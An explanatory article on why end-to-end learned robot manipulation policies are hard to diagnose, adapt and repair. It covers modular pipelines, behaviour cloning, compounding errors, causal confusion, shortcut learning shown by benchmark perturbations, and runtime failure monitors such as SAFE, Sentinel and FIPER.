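# Why learned robot policies are hard to diagnose, adapt and repair after they fail

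## What is an end-to-end robot policy, and what made earlier robots easier to repair?

A robot that handles objects repeats a loop, often many times a second. Cameras and joint sensors take readings, a program chooses a movement, and the motors carry it out. Roboticists call the rule for choosing each movement a policy. It can be written as $a_t = \pi(o_t, q_t \mid \ell)$, where the action $a_t$ at time $t$ depends on the camera images $o_t$, the joint positions $q_t$ and an instruction $\ell$, such as "put the cup on the shelf". An end-to-end policy is a single neural network that computes this whole function, from pixels to movement. Its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, all come from training.

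For decades, engineers built the function from separate programs that passed readable results to one another. When the robot failed, they could go back and read those results. An end-to-end policy leaves few or no such results, which causes much of the difficulty in repairing it.

### Finding a fault in a modular robot

The older design has three parts. Perception estimates where things are, planning decides what to do about them, and control drives the motors along the plan. The layout is still in use. Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TiPToP*, built a current version of it for a robot arm that picks things up and puts them down. One of their examples is the instruction "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray", with a soda can standing in the way of one of the two cracker packets. On the way from instruction to movement the system produces, and an engineer can save:

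1. a depth map, which gives the distance to every point in the camera image;
2. a set of candidate grasps, each a position and angle for the gripper;
3. a labelled box around each object, and a goal in symbols: On(crackers, tray), once for each packet;
4. a solid 3D shape for each object;
5. a list of steps (move the can, pick up the packet, place it) and a timed path for every joint.

A controller then follows the path, to within 5 mm at the gripper.

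Suppose the gripper closes on air beside the packet. The engineer opens the saved results in order. If the box labelled "crackers" sits around a bag of nuts, the fault lies in object recognition. If the label is right but the depth map puts the packet two centimetres too far back, the fault lies in the depth estimator, and every later part worked properly on bad data. If the path ends in the right place but the joint log shows that the arm stopped short, the controller needs attention. *NovaPlan* (2026), which describes another modular system, makes this a rule by attributing each failure to the first stage whose output the next stage cannot use. For example, if a distorted depth estimate ruins the object tracking that follows, the failure counts as a depth estimation error.

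Shen and colleagues did this for all 55 failures in 173 trials. Bad or unstable grasps caused 31, wrong 3D shapes 13, recognition errors 6, and planner timeouts 5. Engineers can use a tally like this to decide what to fix. For instance, the shape errors came largely from a shortcut that wraps each object in the tightest surface without dents, which fills in the inner curve of a banana. An engineer can switch to a slower shape-reconstruction mode that the system already has.

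The tally can't always explain a failure, though. The grasp predictor is a neural network, so the engineer can see that it gave a high score to a grasp that then failed, but not why. The engineer can only replace the predictor or work around it. Modules also interact, so the same visible failure can have different causes. *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (2026) deals with robots that grasp a tool and then use it. Their failures can come from a grasp that does not suit the task, a grip that slips, or the program that takes over after the grasp. The paper adds a separate network to estimate which of these happened. Modular robots were never trivial to debug, but their separate components gave engineers a place to start.

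### Learning from demonstrations

An end-to-end policy usually learns by imitation. A person steers the robot through the task while a computer records the camera images and the commands. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, had the person move two small "leader" arms by hand while two larger arms copied them, and recorded everything 50 times a second. Training then adjusts the weights, written $\theta$, until the network gives high probability to what the person did. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, write the objective as

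$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\, o_t,\, \ell)\sim \mathcal{D}} \big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of demonstrations and $a_{t:t+H}$ stands for the person's next movements. (Here $o_t$ includes the joint positions.) The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the same expression with a minus sign. It is large wherever the policy thought the person's actual movement unlikely. The field's name for this is behaviour cloning.

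The formula has no term for a packet, a grasp or a tray. The network may well compute something like the packet's position as an intermediate step, but the loss doesn't train it to keep that position where an engineer could look it up.

The formula scores a short run of movements, called an action chunk, rather than a single movement. Zhao and colleagues introduced chunks into this kind of imitation because small errors accumulate as a robot drifts from the situations its demonstrators recorded. At 50 commands a second, a ten-second task takes 500 separate decisions, but only ten if the robot chooses commands in chunks of 50. Chunks also handle pauses better, because an image of a motionless arm does not show when the person was about to move again. With about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, the team's robot opened a condiment cup and slotted in a battery with 80 to 90 per cent success.

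Chunks make the record of a failure harder to read. A robot that executes a whole chunk before looking again is acting on an old image. Zhao and colleagues addressed this by computing a new chunk at every time step and averaging all the predictions for the current moment, with weights $w_i = \exp(-m\,i)$, where $i$ counts up from the oldest prediction. This makes the motion smoother, but the command that knocked over the cup is then a blend of predictions from many earlier images and can't be traced to any one of them.

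Many policies also choose their movements partly at random, because demonstrators may do the same task in different ways. Suppose half of them steered 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and half steered 10 cm to the right. A network trained to predict a single movement with the least squared error would predict the average, which goes straight into the obstacle. *Hyper-DP3* (2026) calls the results "mode-averaging artifacts". *Diffusion Policy* (2023) offered the fix that became popular. Its policy starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a plausible movement, so one run can go left and another right. It beat earlier methods by an average of 46.9 per cent across 15 simulated and real tasks.

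This means that someone repairing the robot may not be able to reproduce the failure by putting every object back in its place. The policy of Zhao and colleagues also has a random input, but they fix it at zero when the robot runs, so the same readings produce the same chunk of actions.

### From a vision-language model to a robot policy

Demonstrations are scarcer than the text and pictures on the internet. Developers therefore often start with a vision-language model, a network already trained to answer questions about images, and train it further to output movements. The result is a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

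*OpenVLA* (2024) describes the conversion in detail. The starting model has three parts: a vision encoder that turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, a small projector that converts those lists into the format of word inputs, and a language model with 7 billion weights. Language models produce text as a sequence of tokens, which are word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. To let the model produce movements in the same way, OpenVLA represents each movement as seven numbers, divides the usual range of each number into 256 equal bins, and replaces the 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary with these bins. The model then outputs seven tokens for each movement. It was trained by ordinary next-token prediction on 970,000 recorded robot attempts, with the loss counted only on the action tokens. Training took 14 days on 64 data-centre processors, which helps explain why people don't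 retrain such a model from scratch to fix one bad grasp.

Action tokens are simple, and engineers can log the probability the model assigns to every bin. But they are slow, because the model produces them one after another. OpenVLA runs at about six movements a second on a high-end consumer graphics card. The other common design adds an action expert, a second, smaller set of weights that turns the internal activity of the vision-language model (the backbone) into a whole chunk of continuous movements. *π0* (2024) added an expert of 300 million weights, for 3.3 billion in total, and its successor π0.5 uses the same design.

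The expert in π0.5 learns by flow matching, a close relative of the denoising method above. Training takes a demonstrated chunk $a$ and random noise $\omega$ and mixes them:

$$a^{\tau} = \tau\, a + (1-\tau)\,\omega, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1$$

Given the mixture and the camera images, the expert must predict $\omega - a$, the direction from the good movement towards the noise. When the robot runs, the expert starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps in the opposite direction. The robot receives target positions 50 times a second.

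The backbone and the expert have an interface of sorts, like the one between perception and planning in older robots, but it carries large arrays of unlabelled numbers. π0.5 does have one readable step, a subtask such as "pick up the plate" that it writes before moving. The movement then depends on this subtask and no longer on the original instruction. If the robot reaches for the wrong thing, an engineer can check whether the subtask was already wrong. If the subtask was right but the plate still fell, the next thing the engineer can read is the motor targets, which simple hand-written controllers follow without any path planning or collision check.

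### Why developers gave up the readable steps

The early case for training a robot policy end to end rests on an experiment with a PR2, a two-armed research robot. In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) tested whether vision and control work better when they learn together. They compared three versions of a network with 92,000 weights, which is tiny by present standards. The first was trained end to end. In the second, the vision layers learned separately to locate the target, then passed their internal features to the control layers. The third passed on only the estimated pose, meaning the target's position and orientation. This last version resembles a modular robot because a person can check the pose estimate before it reaches the control layers.

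| Task, at the target positions used in training | End to end | Separate vision, features passed on | Separate vision, only the pose passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a coat hanger on a rack | 100% | 88.9% | 55.6% |
| Put a block into a shape-sorting cube | 96.3% | 70.4% | 0% |
| Fit a toy hammer's claw under a nail | 91.1% | 62.2% | 8.9% |
| Screw a cap onto a bottle | 88.9% | 55.6% | not reported |

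The pose estimate, an intermediate value that people could read, had been the bottleneck. It was accurate to about 1 cm, and several of the tasks allowed an error of only a few millimetres. The hanger task, which needs the least precision, was the only one the pose-only version could do with any regularity. After joint training, the vision layers tracked more points on the target object and the robot's arm, and fewer in the background, than the layers trained to estimate pose.

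The 0 per cent partly reflects the computer vision of 2015 and a pose estimator trained on about a thousand images, so it should not be generalised to all modular robots. Levine and colleagues reasonably argued that millimetre accuracy was hard to reach even with calibrated cameras, but the gap should shrink as perception improves. Their end-to-end policies had limits too, and did poorly when the background changed drastically.

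Other arguments for end-to-end policies do not depend on camera quality. Zhao and colleagues argue that to plan how to pry open the lid of the condiment cup, an engineer would need a model of how the plastic bends and where the fingers touch it, whereas a policy that watches and reacts does not. In *Science and Engineering for Learning Robots* (2021), the roboticist Eric Jang used the example of spreading jam on toast. The jar may be nearly empty, the toaster unplugged, or the last slice of the loaf lying crust side up, and he thought it hopeless to write code for every such case. He also conceded that neural networks are opaque, which makes debugging them at scale hard.

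So developers traded inspection for performance, and in 2015 that trade looked very good on delicate tasks. The case for it is less one-sided now. In the 2026 comparison by Shen and colleagues, their modular system succeeded in 98 of 165 trials and a version of π0.5 in 55, although the learned policy did better when a grasp slipped and the robot had to try again.

### Three meanings of "black box"

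People call end-to-end policies black boxes, and they mean at least three different things by it.

Sometimes the owner withholds the weights. The OpenVLA team complained in 2024 that outsiders could see little of earlier VLAs' architecture, training procedures and data. Publication at least partly solves this problem. The team released OpenVLA's weights, code and robot data, but the model builds on vision and language components whose makers had released the weights without the training data.

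Even when anyone can download a robot policy's weights, sometimes nobody can explain what they do. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) worked with two open models, OpenVLA and π0. They still judged that methods for interpreting such models "fall far short of classical robotics pipelines", where explicit equations describe how the arm moves. An engineer can print every activation (the numbers each layer computes for a given image) and still not know why the gripper opened early.

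In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) writes that changes in lighting, in the wording of an instruction, or in an object's shape or position can make a VLA fail in ways its designers may be unable to anticipate.

A robot can have one of these problems without the others. A company could keep its weights secret and sell a robot that behaves the same way every day for years. Engineers can read every stage of the modular arm with the crackers, yet its grasps still slip unexpectedly. It matters which problem a complaint is about, because fixing one can leave the others unsolved. Releasing the weights doesn't by itself explain what a robot does, and a good explanation of one failure may not help anyone predict the next.

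### Diagnosis, adaptation and correction

Dealing with a failure involves three jobs. Diagnosis means finding the cause in enough detail to know what to change. Adaptation means making the robot work under conditions its makers did not prepare it for, such as another arm, another kitchen or different light. Correction means any input from a person or program, during or after a failure, meant to change what the robot does, from a spoken "a bit to the left" to a new round of training.

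Diagnosing a robot's failure and correcting it are separate jobs. An operator can take over the controls and correct the robot without knowing what went wrong, and a developer who fully understands a fault may still have no way to fix it.

A robot's design affects how hard it is to adapt to new hardware. Shen and colleagues moved their modular system to a different arm, a UR5e, in a few hours by supplying a geometric description of the arm, a configuration file and the code to connect its camera and controller. Häon and colleagues wanted to run a variant of π0 on a closely related arm, the UR5, which had not appeared in the policy's training data in their setup. Without further training, the policy could not reasonably do the tasks. They recorded 75 demonstrations for one task and 120 for another, then fine-tuned the policy (trained it further) on the new data. This was not an enormous effort,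 but it changed the weights that all the policy's other skills also use.

Much of the evidence on all three jobs comes from simulation, where failures do no physical damage, and two benchmarks are used often. LIBERO, by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), has 130 tasks with written instructions and 50 human demonstrations for each task. The tasks are in four groups that vary the objects, their arrangement, the goal or all of these. RoboTwin 2.0, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), has 50 tasks for five types of two-armed robot and randomly varies the clutter, lighting, background, table height and wording of the instruction.

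## Why does watching a failure not reveal its cause?

A video of a robot's failure may not reveal the cause, because different errors can produce exactly the same movement. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that reaches for a black bowl and closes its gripper a few centimetres short. The policy may have misjudged the bowl's position and closed the gripper where it had computed the bowl to be. Or it may have located the bowl correctly but started to close the gripper too early.

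If the policy misjudged the bowl's position, a developer might check the camera or record demonstrations with the bowl in more places. Those repairs would do little for a gripper that closes too soon. An end-to-end policy keeps no readable estimate of the bowl's position that the developer could use to tell which fault occurred.

Even knowing which fault occurred would not explain why the policy misjudged the position or closed the gripper early. Several known mechanisms could produce either fault, and more than one can contribute to the same failure.

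### Small errors lead to unfamiliar states

A policy trained by behaviour cloning learns from situations that a human demonstrator encountered. When the robot runs, its own movements determine what the cameras show next. Suppose the arm drifts a centimetre to the left on its way to the bowl. The demonstrator was never there, so the network's next movement is likely to be a little worse, which takes the arm further from anything in the training data. By the time the gripper closes, the policy may be both misjudging the position and closing early, even though the trouble began with the drift.

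Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator at step $t$, measured in situations the demonstrator reaches, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over the task.

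1. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in a familiar situation. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$.
2. After that mistake, training guarantees nothing. In the worst case every step from $t$ onwards goes wrong, which adds a cost of at most $T-t+1$.
3. Adding up over all the steps at which the first mistake could come gives

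$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon$$

The policy's expected total cost $J(\pi)$ and the demonstrator's $J(\pi^*)$ satisfy $J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that this bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost grows with the square of the task's length $T$.

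Suppose a robot arm receives 50 commands a second. In familiar situations, its policy gets one command in 10,000 wrong, but after the first mistake every later command is wrong too. A ten-second task has 500 commands, of which about 12 are wrong on average. A twenty-second task has about 48 wrong commands, four times as many. If the arm recovered immediately after every mistake, the averages would be 0.05 and 0.1.

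The runs are also more uneven than the average of 12 suggests. About 95 per cent of the ten-second runs contain no mistake, and the other 5 per cent contain roughly 250 wrong commands each. Someone who watches one of the runs with mistakes sees hundreds of bad movements that all follow from the first, which may have been too small to notice.

Real robots often do better than this worst case. Ross and colleagues also showed that if the demonstrator could take over after any mistake and correct it with an added penalty of at most $u$, the policy's total penalty would exceed the demonstrator's by at most $uT\epsilon$, which grows only in proportion to the task's length. The value of $u$ is small for a slightly misplaced gripper and large for a smashed glass. But here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in situations that the policy itself gets into, and ordinary demonstrations contain few examples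 of those. Action chunks also help by leaving fewer separate decisions to get wrong, though each one is harder to predict.

### Causal confusion

A policy that fails may have learned roughly the right rule and made an occasional error, or it may have learned a wrong rule that fits the demonstrations almost perfectly.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two identical networks that learn to drive from recordings of a person. Network A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both networks reach a low training loss, but on the road B drives well and A does not. A has learned to brake when the light is on, so it treats an effect of braking as the cause.

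The loss doesn't reveal this problem. Suppose the driver brakes for a pedestrian for three seconds and the camera takes ten images a second. The rule "brake if the light is on" gives the right answer for 29 of the 30 images. It fails only on the first, taken before the light comes on, which matters most because that is when the car has to start braking. On the road, nobody presses the pedal for network A, so the light stays off and the car doesn't brake. Testing A on recordings kept out of training wouldn't expose the problem either, because the light also comes on when the driver brakes in those recordings.

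In a video of the resulting accident, the network would appear to have failed to detect the pedestrian. A developer might then add more recordings with pedestrians, all with the same light in view. A better test is to change only the suspected cause. If switching on the light makes the car brake on an empty road, the network is using the light as a cue to brake.

De Haan and colleagues used this idea to search over subsets of a network's inputs. They trained one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it could act on any subset. They then ran it with different subsets and compared the scores, or asked an expert what to do in the situations where its actions differed most between subsets.

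They also showed that the confusion arises easily. In simple control tasks and Atari games, they let some policies observe the previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action played worse even though its held-out error was lower.

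An earlier driving experiment, cited in the same paper, shows the same reversal. A policy given the car's recent path predicted held-out human driving better than one without it. But when driving, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though collision counts varied widely. Held-out prediction, the usual check on a trained network, can therefore rank the worse policy higher.

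Joint positions may mislead a robot arm's policy in the same way as the brake light. Many policies receive these positions as input, often including how far the gripper is open. In every demonstration, whenever the fingers are half closed, the person is closing them. A policy could therefore learn to keep closing the fingers once they have started to move, and a small twitch would then shut the gripper before it reached the bowl. Nobody has shown that this happened in the bowl example, but the video would look the same if it had.

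*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists several documented failures of a related kind. Some driving policies learn that a stopped car stays stopped, some policies repeat their previous action, and some general-purpose robot policies tie their movements to the camera's viewpoint. Guo and colleagues also mention a paper that disputes this diagnosis and attributes such failures to the drift into unfamiliar states described above. In their view, the hazard remains whatever it is called, and each instance has so far needed its own fix.

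They add a case that arises during repair. A developer freezes a failing policy and trains a small second network to supply the difference between the operator's action $a_h$ and the policy's action $a_b$. The robot then executes the sum:

$$a_b + (a_h - a_b) = a_h$$

If the small network also receives $a_b$ as an input, it can produce the $-a_b$ part of its target by copying that input with the sign flipped. The original policy's action then cancels out, and the small network has to learn $a_h$, the operator's entire action, from a handful of corrections. Guo and colleagues proved that more data doesn't remove this problem. Their solution is to leave $a_b$ out of the small network's inputs.

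### Shortcuts learned from narrow data

A policy can learn the wrong thing even without a misleading light. If the bowl stands in nearly the same place in every demonstration, the policy can succeed by going to that place. Nobody will notice this on a benchmark that keeps the bowl there.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such shortcuts by changing one thing at a time in the LIBERO benchmark. The researchers moved or turned the camera, started the arm in a different pose, reworded the instruction, changed the lighting or the background textures, added noise to the images, and added or moved objects. The table gives success rates for three of the ten models tested. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that also uses a camera on the robot's wrist.

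| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1% | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8% | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Background | 25.3% | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Image noise | 19.3% | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 31.6% | 77.1% | 70.4% |

To check whether the 81.5 per cent for reworded instructions reflected a grasp of language, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all. On the group of tasks that vary the object, its success rate hardly changed. When they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", with both items in the scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the soup anyway. Even a successful run can therefore mislead someone watching it, because a robot that picks up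 the soup when told to might have done so whatever the instruction was.

The layout results have a similar explanation. Extra objects on the table did little harm to several models, but moving the target object did a lot. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had memorised positions. The policy may therefore have misjudged the bowl's position in another way, by closing the gripper where the bowl usually stood in training.

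Narrow training data explains some of these drops better than others. Fei and colleagues trained one variant of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful attempts in varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent with a changed camera, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with a changed starting pose.

Newer policies handle changed conditions better, though many still do poorly with some kinds of change. The policy tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeds in 96.75 per cent of standard LIBERO attempts and 80.03 per cent of the LIBERO-Plus variants, and does worst with changed starting poses (60.77 per cent) and cameras (65.67 per cent). The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds 96.2 per cent of the time with changed starting poses, but only 60.9 per cent with changed cameras. Guo and colleagues report 99.6 per cent success on selected LIBERO-Plus tasks for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose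 model from OpenAI, using only careful prompting. The drops in the table therefore reflect particular policies and their training, not a general limit of learned robots.

These tests locate a weakness by changing one thing at a time, but in a real kitchen several things change at once, and their effects don't simply multiply. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate falls from 97.1 per cent to 59.7 per cent when the camera moves and to 37.2 per cent when the starting pose changes. If the effects multiplied, it would succeed about 23 per cent of the time when both change. Fei and colleagues measured pairs of changes over 2,000 trials each and found that the combined results were consistently worse than multiplying predicts. A failure may then have no single cause, because the robot would have coped with either change alone.

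### Failures that begin in an earlier step

Longer jobs are also harder to diagnose because the step that visibly fails may not be the one that went wrong. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University, Alibaba and other institutions, tested simulated mobile robots on 20 kitchen tasks. A language model chose one subtask at a time, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) carried it out. The VLA succeeded in 80 per cent of single-skill tests, but the robot completed 19 of 100 attempts when tasks required it to chain skills together and move between work areas.

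Some of that fall comes from multiplying the success rates of the stages. If every stage succeeds independently with probability 0.8, a task with $H$ stages succeeds with probability $0.8^H$, which is 41 per cent for four stages and under 4 per cent for fifteen, the longest task in the set. Averaged over the 20 tasks, the predicted success rate is 41.0 per cent, more than double the robot's 19 per cent. With independent stages, a result of 19 per cent would require a success rate of about 64 per cent per stage. The comparison is rough, because the chained tasks also require planning and driving, which add errors. The planner could also retry failed subtasks, though, which should have pushed the result above the prediction.

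Wang, Li and colleagues traced each of the 81 failures to the earliest error that the robot never put right:

- **Planning** (17 failures, 21.0 per cent): the planner chose the wrong target or lost track of what the robot had already done.
- **Navigation and base position** (21 failures, 25.9 per cent): the robot got stuck, or stopped where its arm could not do the next job properly.
- **Manipulation** (43 failures, 53.1 per cent): the robot was in a suitable place but missed, dropped or misplaced the object.

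The mistake visible in a video can result from an earlier one. If a robot parks where its arm can't reach an object, the gripper will miss, and this will look like a bad grasp on video. Improving the robot's grasping won't fix the problem, because the error was in where it parked.

For these labels, the reviewers used the planner's history, the robot's joint readings and the simulator's exact record of where every object was, as well as video. Three runs of Codex, an AI coding agent, suggested the point of failure, and people checked the suggestions. On a sample of 30 failures, all three reviewers agreed on 26. That is good agreement, but the reviewers had exact object positions, which are not available in a real kitchen.

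Earlier faults can also hide later ones. When the team added aids for planning, parking and aligning the gripper, success rose from 19 to 47 per cent. Yet manipulation failures also rose, from 43 to 47, because twelve attempts that had previously failed at planning or navigation now got far enough to fail at manipulation. A developer who looked only at the total number of manipulation failures might conclude that the changes had damaged the robot's grasping.

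Even a stage that finishes properly can leave the robot in a bad position for the next one. *Causeway* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three VLAs on 71 pairs of LIBERO tasks, giving the robot a new instruction during or just after another task. From a clean start, all three models succeeded almost every time. After a switch, π0.5 succeeded in 26.0 per cent of trials, GR00T N1.5 (a model from Nvidia) in 9.9 per cent and OpenVLA-OFT in 3.4 per cent. The paper uses the term "task island" for a state from which a policy can't begin a task that it otherwise does well.

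They then tested whether the arm's position was the cause. They kept the weights and the new instruction the same but placed OpenVLA-OFT's arm in a pose from the new task's demonstrations. When the instruction switched in the middle of the first task, this raised success from below 6 per cent to over 90 per cent. When the switch came after the first task had finished, success rose only from 2.2 to 49.4 per cent, probably in part because that task had also moved objects in the scene.

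Some mismatches matter much more than others. Starting up to 30 mm away from a demonstrated approach did little harm. Twisting the wrist 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) in one direction lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points, while twisting it 0.5 radians in the other direction made no measurable difference. The harmful 9-degree twist would be very hard to spot by eye.

On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent of attempts at each task from the standard starting position, but in only 6 of 35 trials (17.1 per cent) straight after another task. In the failures, the arm stalled or kept moving towards the first task's object. The policy followed the same instructions from the standard position, but anyone watching the failures would reasonably think that it was unable to follow the new instruction.

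## How can a failure be detected while the robot is working?

An end-to-end policy outputs a movement whatever its cameras show, so an arm that stalls beside the wrong object still receives motor commands. A planner in a modular robot can run out of time and report that it found no path, but an end-to-end policy has no equivalent output. Developers who want a warning therefore add a runtime monitor, a separate program that computes a score at every step and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

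A monitor should catch most failures, leave successful runs alone and raise the alarm early enough to be useful. Each of these is easy to achieve alone. For example, a program that raises an alarm at the first step of every run catches every failure immediately, but it also stops the runs that would have succeeded.

### The policy's own confidence

The obvious score to try is the policy's confidence. OpenVLA assigns a probability to each action token, so a monitor could raise an alarm when the probabilities drop. *SAFE* (2025) tested four versions of this idea on ten long LIBERO tasks and measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For OpenVLA, all four versions had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.54.

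A token's probability reflects how well a movement fits the demonstrations, given the current image. A policy that has learned to reach for the soup whatever the instruction can therefore assign a high probability to that movement even when it is the wrong one.

For policies with an action expert, the probability of a chunk is hard to compute because the chunk starts as random noise. A monitor can instead draw several chunks for the same image and measure how much they differ, but variance, the usual measure of spread, is misleading here. Suppose half the samples pass an obstacle 10 cm to the left and half pass it 10 cm to the right. Every sample is fine, yet the variance is 100 cm². If the samples were spread evenly between those two paths, many would go straight into the obstacle, but the variance would be only about 33 cm².

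*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) uses entropy instead. It sorts the samples into bins and measures how widely they are spread across the bins. With ten 2 cm bins, the good policy fills two (an entropy of 1 bit) and the confused one fills all ten (3.3 bits), so entropy ranks the two policies correctly.

### Sentinel: do successive plans agree?

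Agia and colleagues developed Sentinel, which checks for erratic behaviour by comparing successive action chunks. Suppose a policy predicts 16 movements, executes eight, then takes a new observation and predicts another 16. The last eight movements of the old chunk and the first eight of the new one cover the same moments. They mostly agree in a good run, but in a failing run the old chunk may go round an obstacle on the left and the new one on the right.

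Since the policy is partly random, two single chunks can disagree harmlessly. Sentinel therefore draws a batch of chunks each time and compares the batches. If the policy predicts again every $k$ steps, the score after $j$ rounds, at time $t = jk$, is

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat{D}\big(\bar{\pi}_{ik},\, \tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}\big)$$

Here $\bar{\pi}_{ik}$ is the overlapping part of the chunks predicted at step $ik$, and $\tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}$ is the prediction for the same moments made $k$ steps later. $\hat{D}$ is a statistical distance between the two batches of predictions. It can be the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of samples within each batch with their similarity across batches, and is near zero when the batches are distributed similarly. Because the distances are summed, slight but constant jitter can eventually trigger an alarm.

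A robot that smoothly puts the cup on the wrong shelf produces chunks that agree with one another. To catch such failures, Sentinel also sends a vision-language model the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and asks whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable when the arm has stalled but too slow when it is swinging towards a shelf. When given a single image instead of the video, the model judged every successful run in one simulated task to be a failure.

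Agia tested Sentinel on diffusion policies. In a simulated task where two mobile robots close a box, the chunk comparison detected 99 per cent of failures with 6 per cent false alarms. In tests where the robots mostly failed without behaving erratically, it detected only 44 per cent. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93 per cent but increased the false-alarm rate by 7 per cent. On a real robot pushing a chair, the chunk comparison detected eight of ten failures, and the combination detected all ten, after 9.6 seconds on average. Each method raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

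The box task also shows that a monitor can raise false alarms if it flags anything unfamiliar. Three alternative monitors that measured how unusual the images looked raised an alarm on every successful run with an altered box.

Chunk comparison has done less well on some VLAs. In *Progress Probes $P^2$*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.48 for it with π0.5 on six simulated tasks, no better than guessing. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) found that on LIBERO-Plus it separated failures from successes almost perfectly with the smaller X-VLA but poorly with π0.5. Erratic planning seems to accompany failure in only some policies.

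### SAFE: scoring the policy's activations

SAFE takes the activations from a VLA's last layer and feeds them to a small second network. In its simpler version the score is

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

where $e_\tau$ is the activations at step $\tau$, $g$ is the small network and $\sigma$ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score up throughout failed runs and down throughout successful ones. The only label it needs is whether each run succeeded, so nobody has to mark the moment when things went wrong.

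SAFE is based on an observation about π0-FAST, a relative of π0 that outputs action tokens. When researchers plotted π0-FAST's activations on ten LIBERO tasks, failing runs from different tasks fell in the same region, so a monitor trained on some tasks might work on others. In simulation, SAFE reached an average AUROC of 0.78 across several VLAs on tasks it had not been trained on. Its AUROC for OpenVLA was 0.73, so that model's activations contain information about failure that its token probabilities barely reflect. SAFE adds less than a millisecond of computation per step.

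AUROC does not measure when the alarm comes. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this for π0.5 on their six simulated tasks, with thresholds that allowed 5 per cent false alarms. A version of SAFE with a memory of earlier steps had detected 11 per cent of failures a quarter of the way through the run, 37 per cent by halfway and 72 per cent by the end.

With a real arm on tasks absent from training, the AUROC of the two SAFE versions fell to 0.60 and 0.51. These figures come from scoring individual moments, which is harder than scoring whole runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues' own monitor reached 0.81. It estimates from the activations how much of the task remains, and raises an alarm when the robot falls behind schedule. These results are noisy, though, because each task had only 20 runs. Their monitor scored 0.84 on pouring coffee beans when that task was left out of its training, and 0.26 when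 it was included.

### Monitors that need no failed runs

SAFE has to be trained on examples of failure. For its real-robot test, the researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 tasks. Collecting failures this way is slow, and it is unwise when the robot is handling knives or glassware.

Römer and colleagues' monitor, FIPER, needs only 10 to 50 successful runs. It combines the entropy score with a measure of unfamiliarity that uses two networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce its output on observations from successful runs. The second network's error grows on observations unlike those, so the error measures how unfamiliar the situation is. FIPER adds up each score over a short recent window and raises an alarm only when both are high. Either score alone can be high in a run that goes well, because a policy can often cope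 with an unfamiliar view, and demonstrators' varied habits can make its movements scatter briefly.

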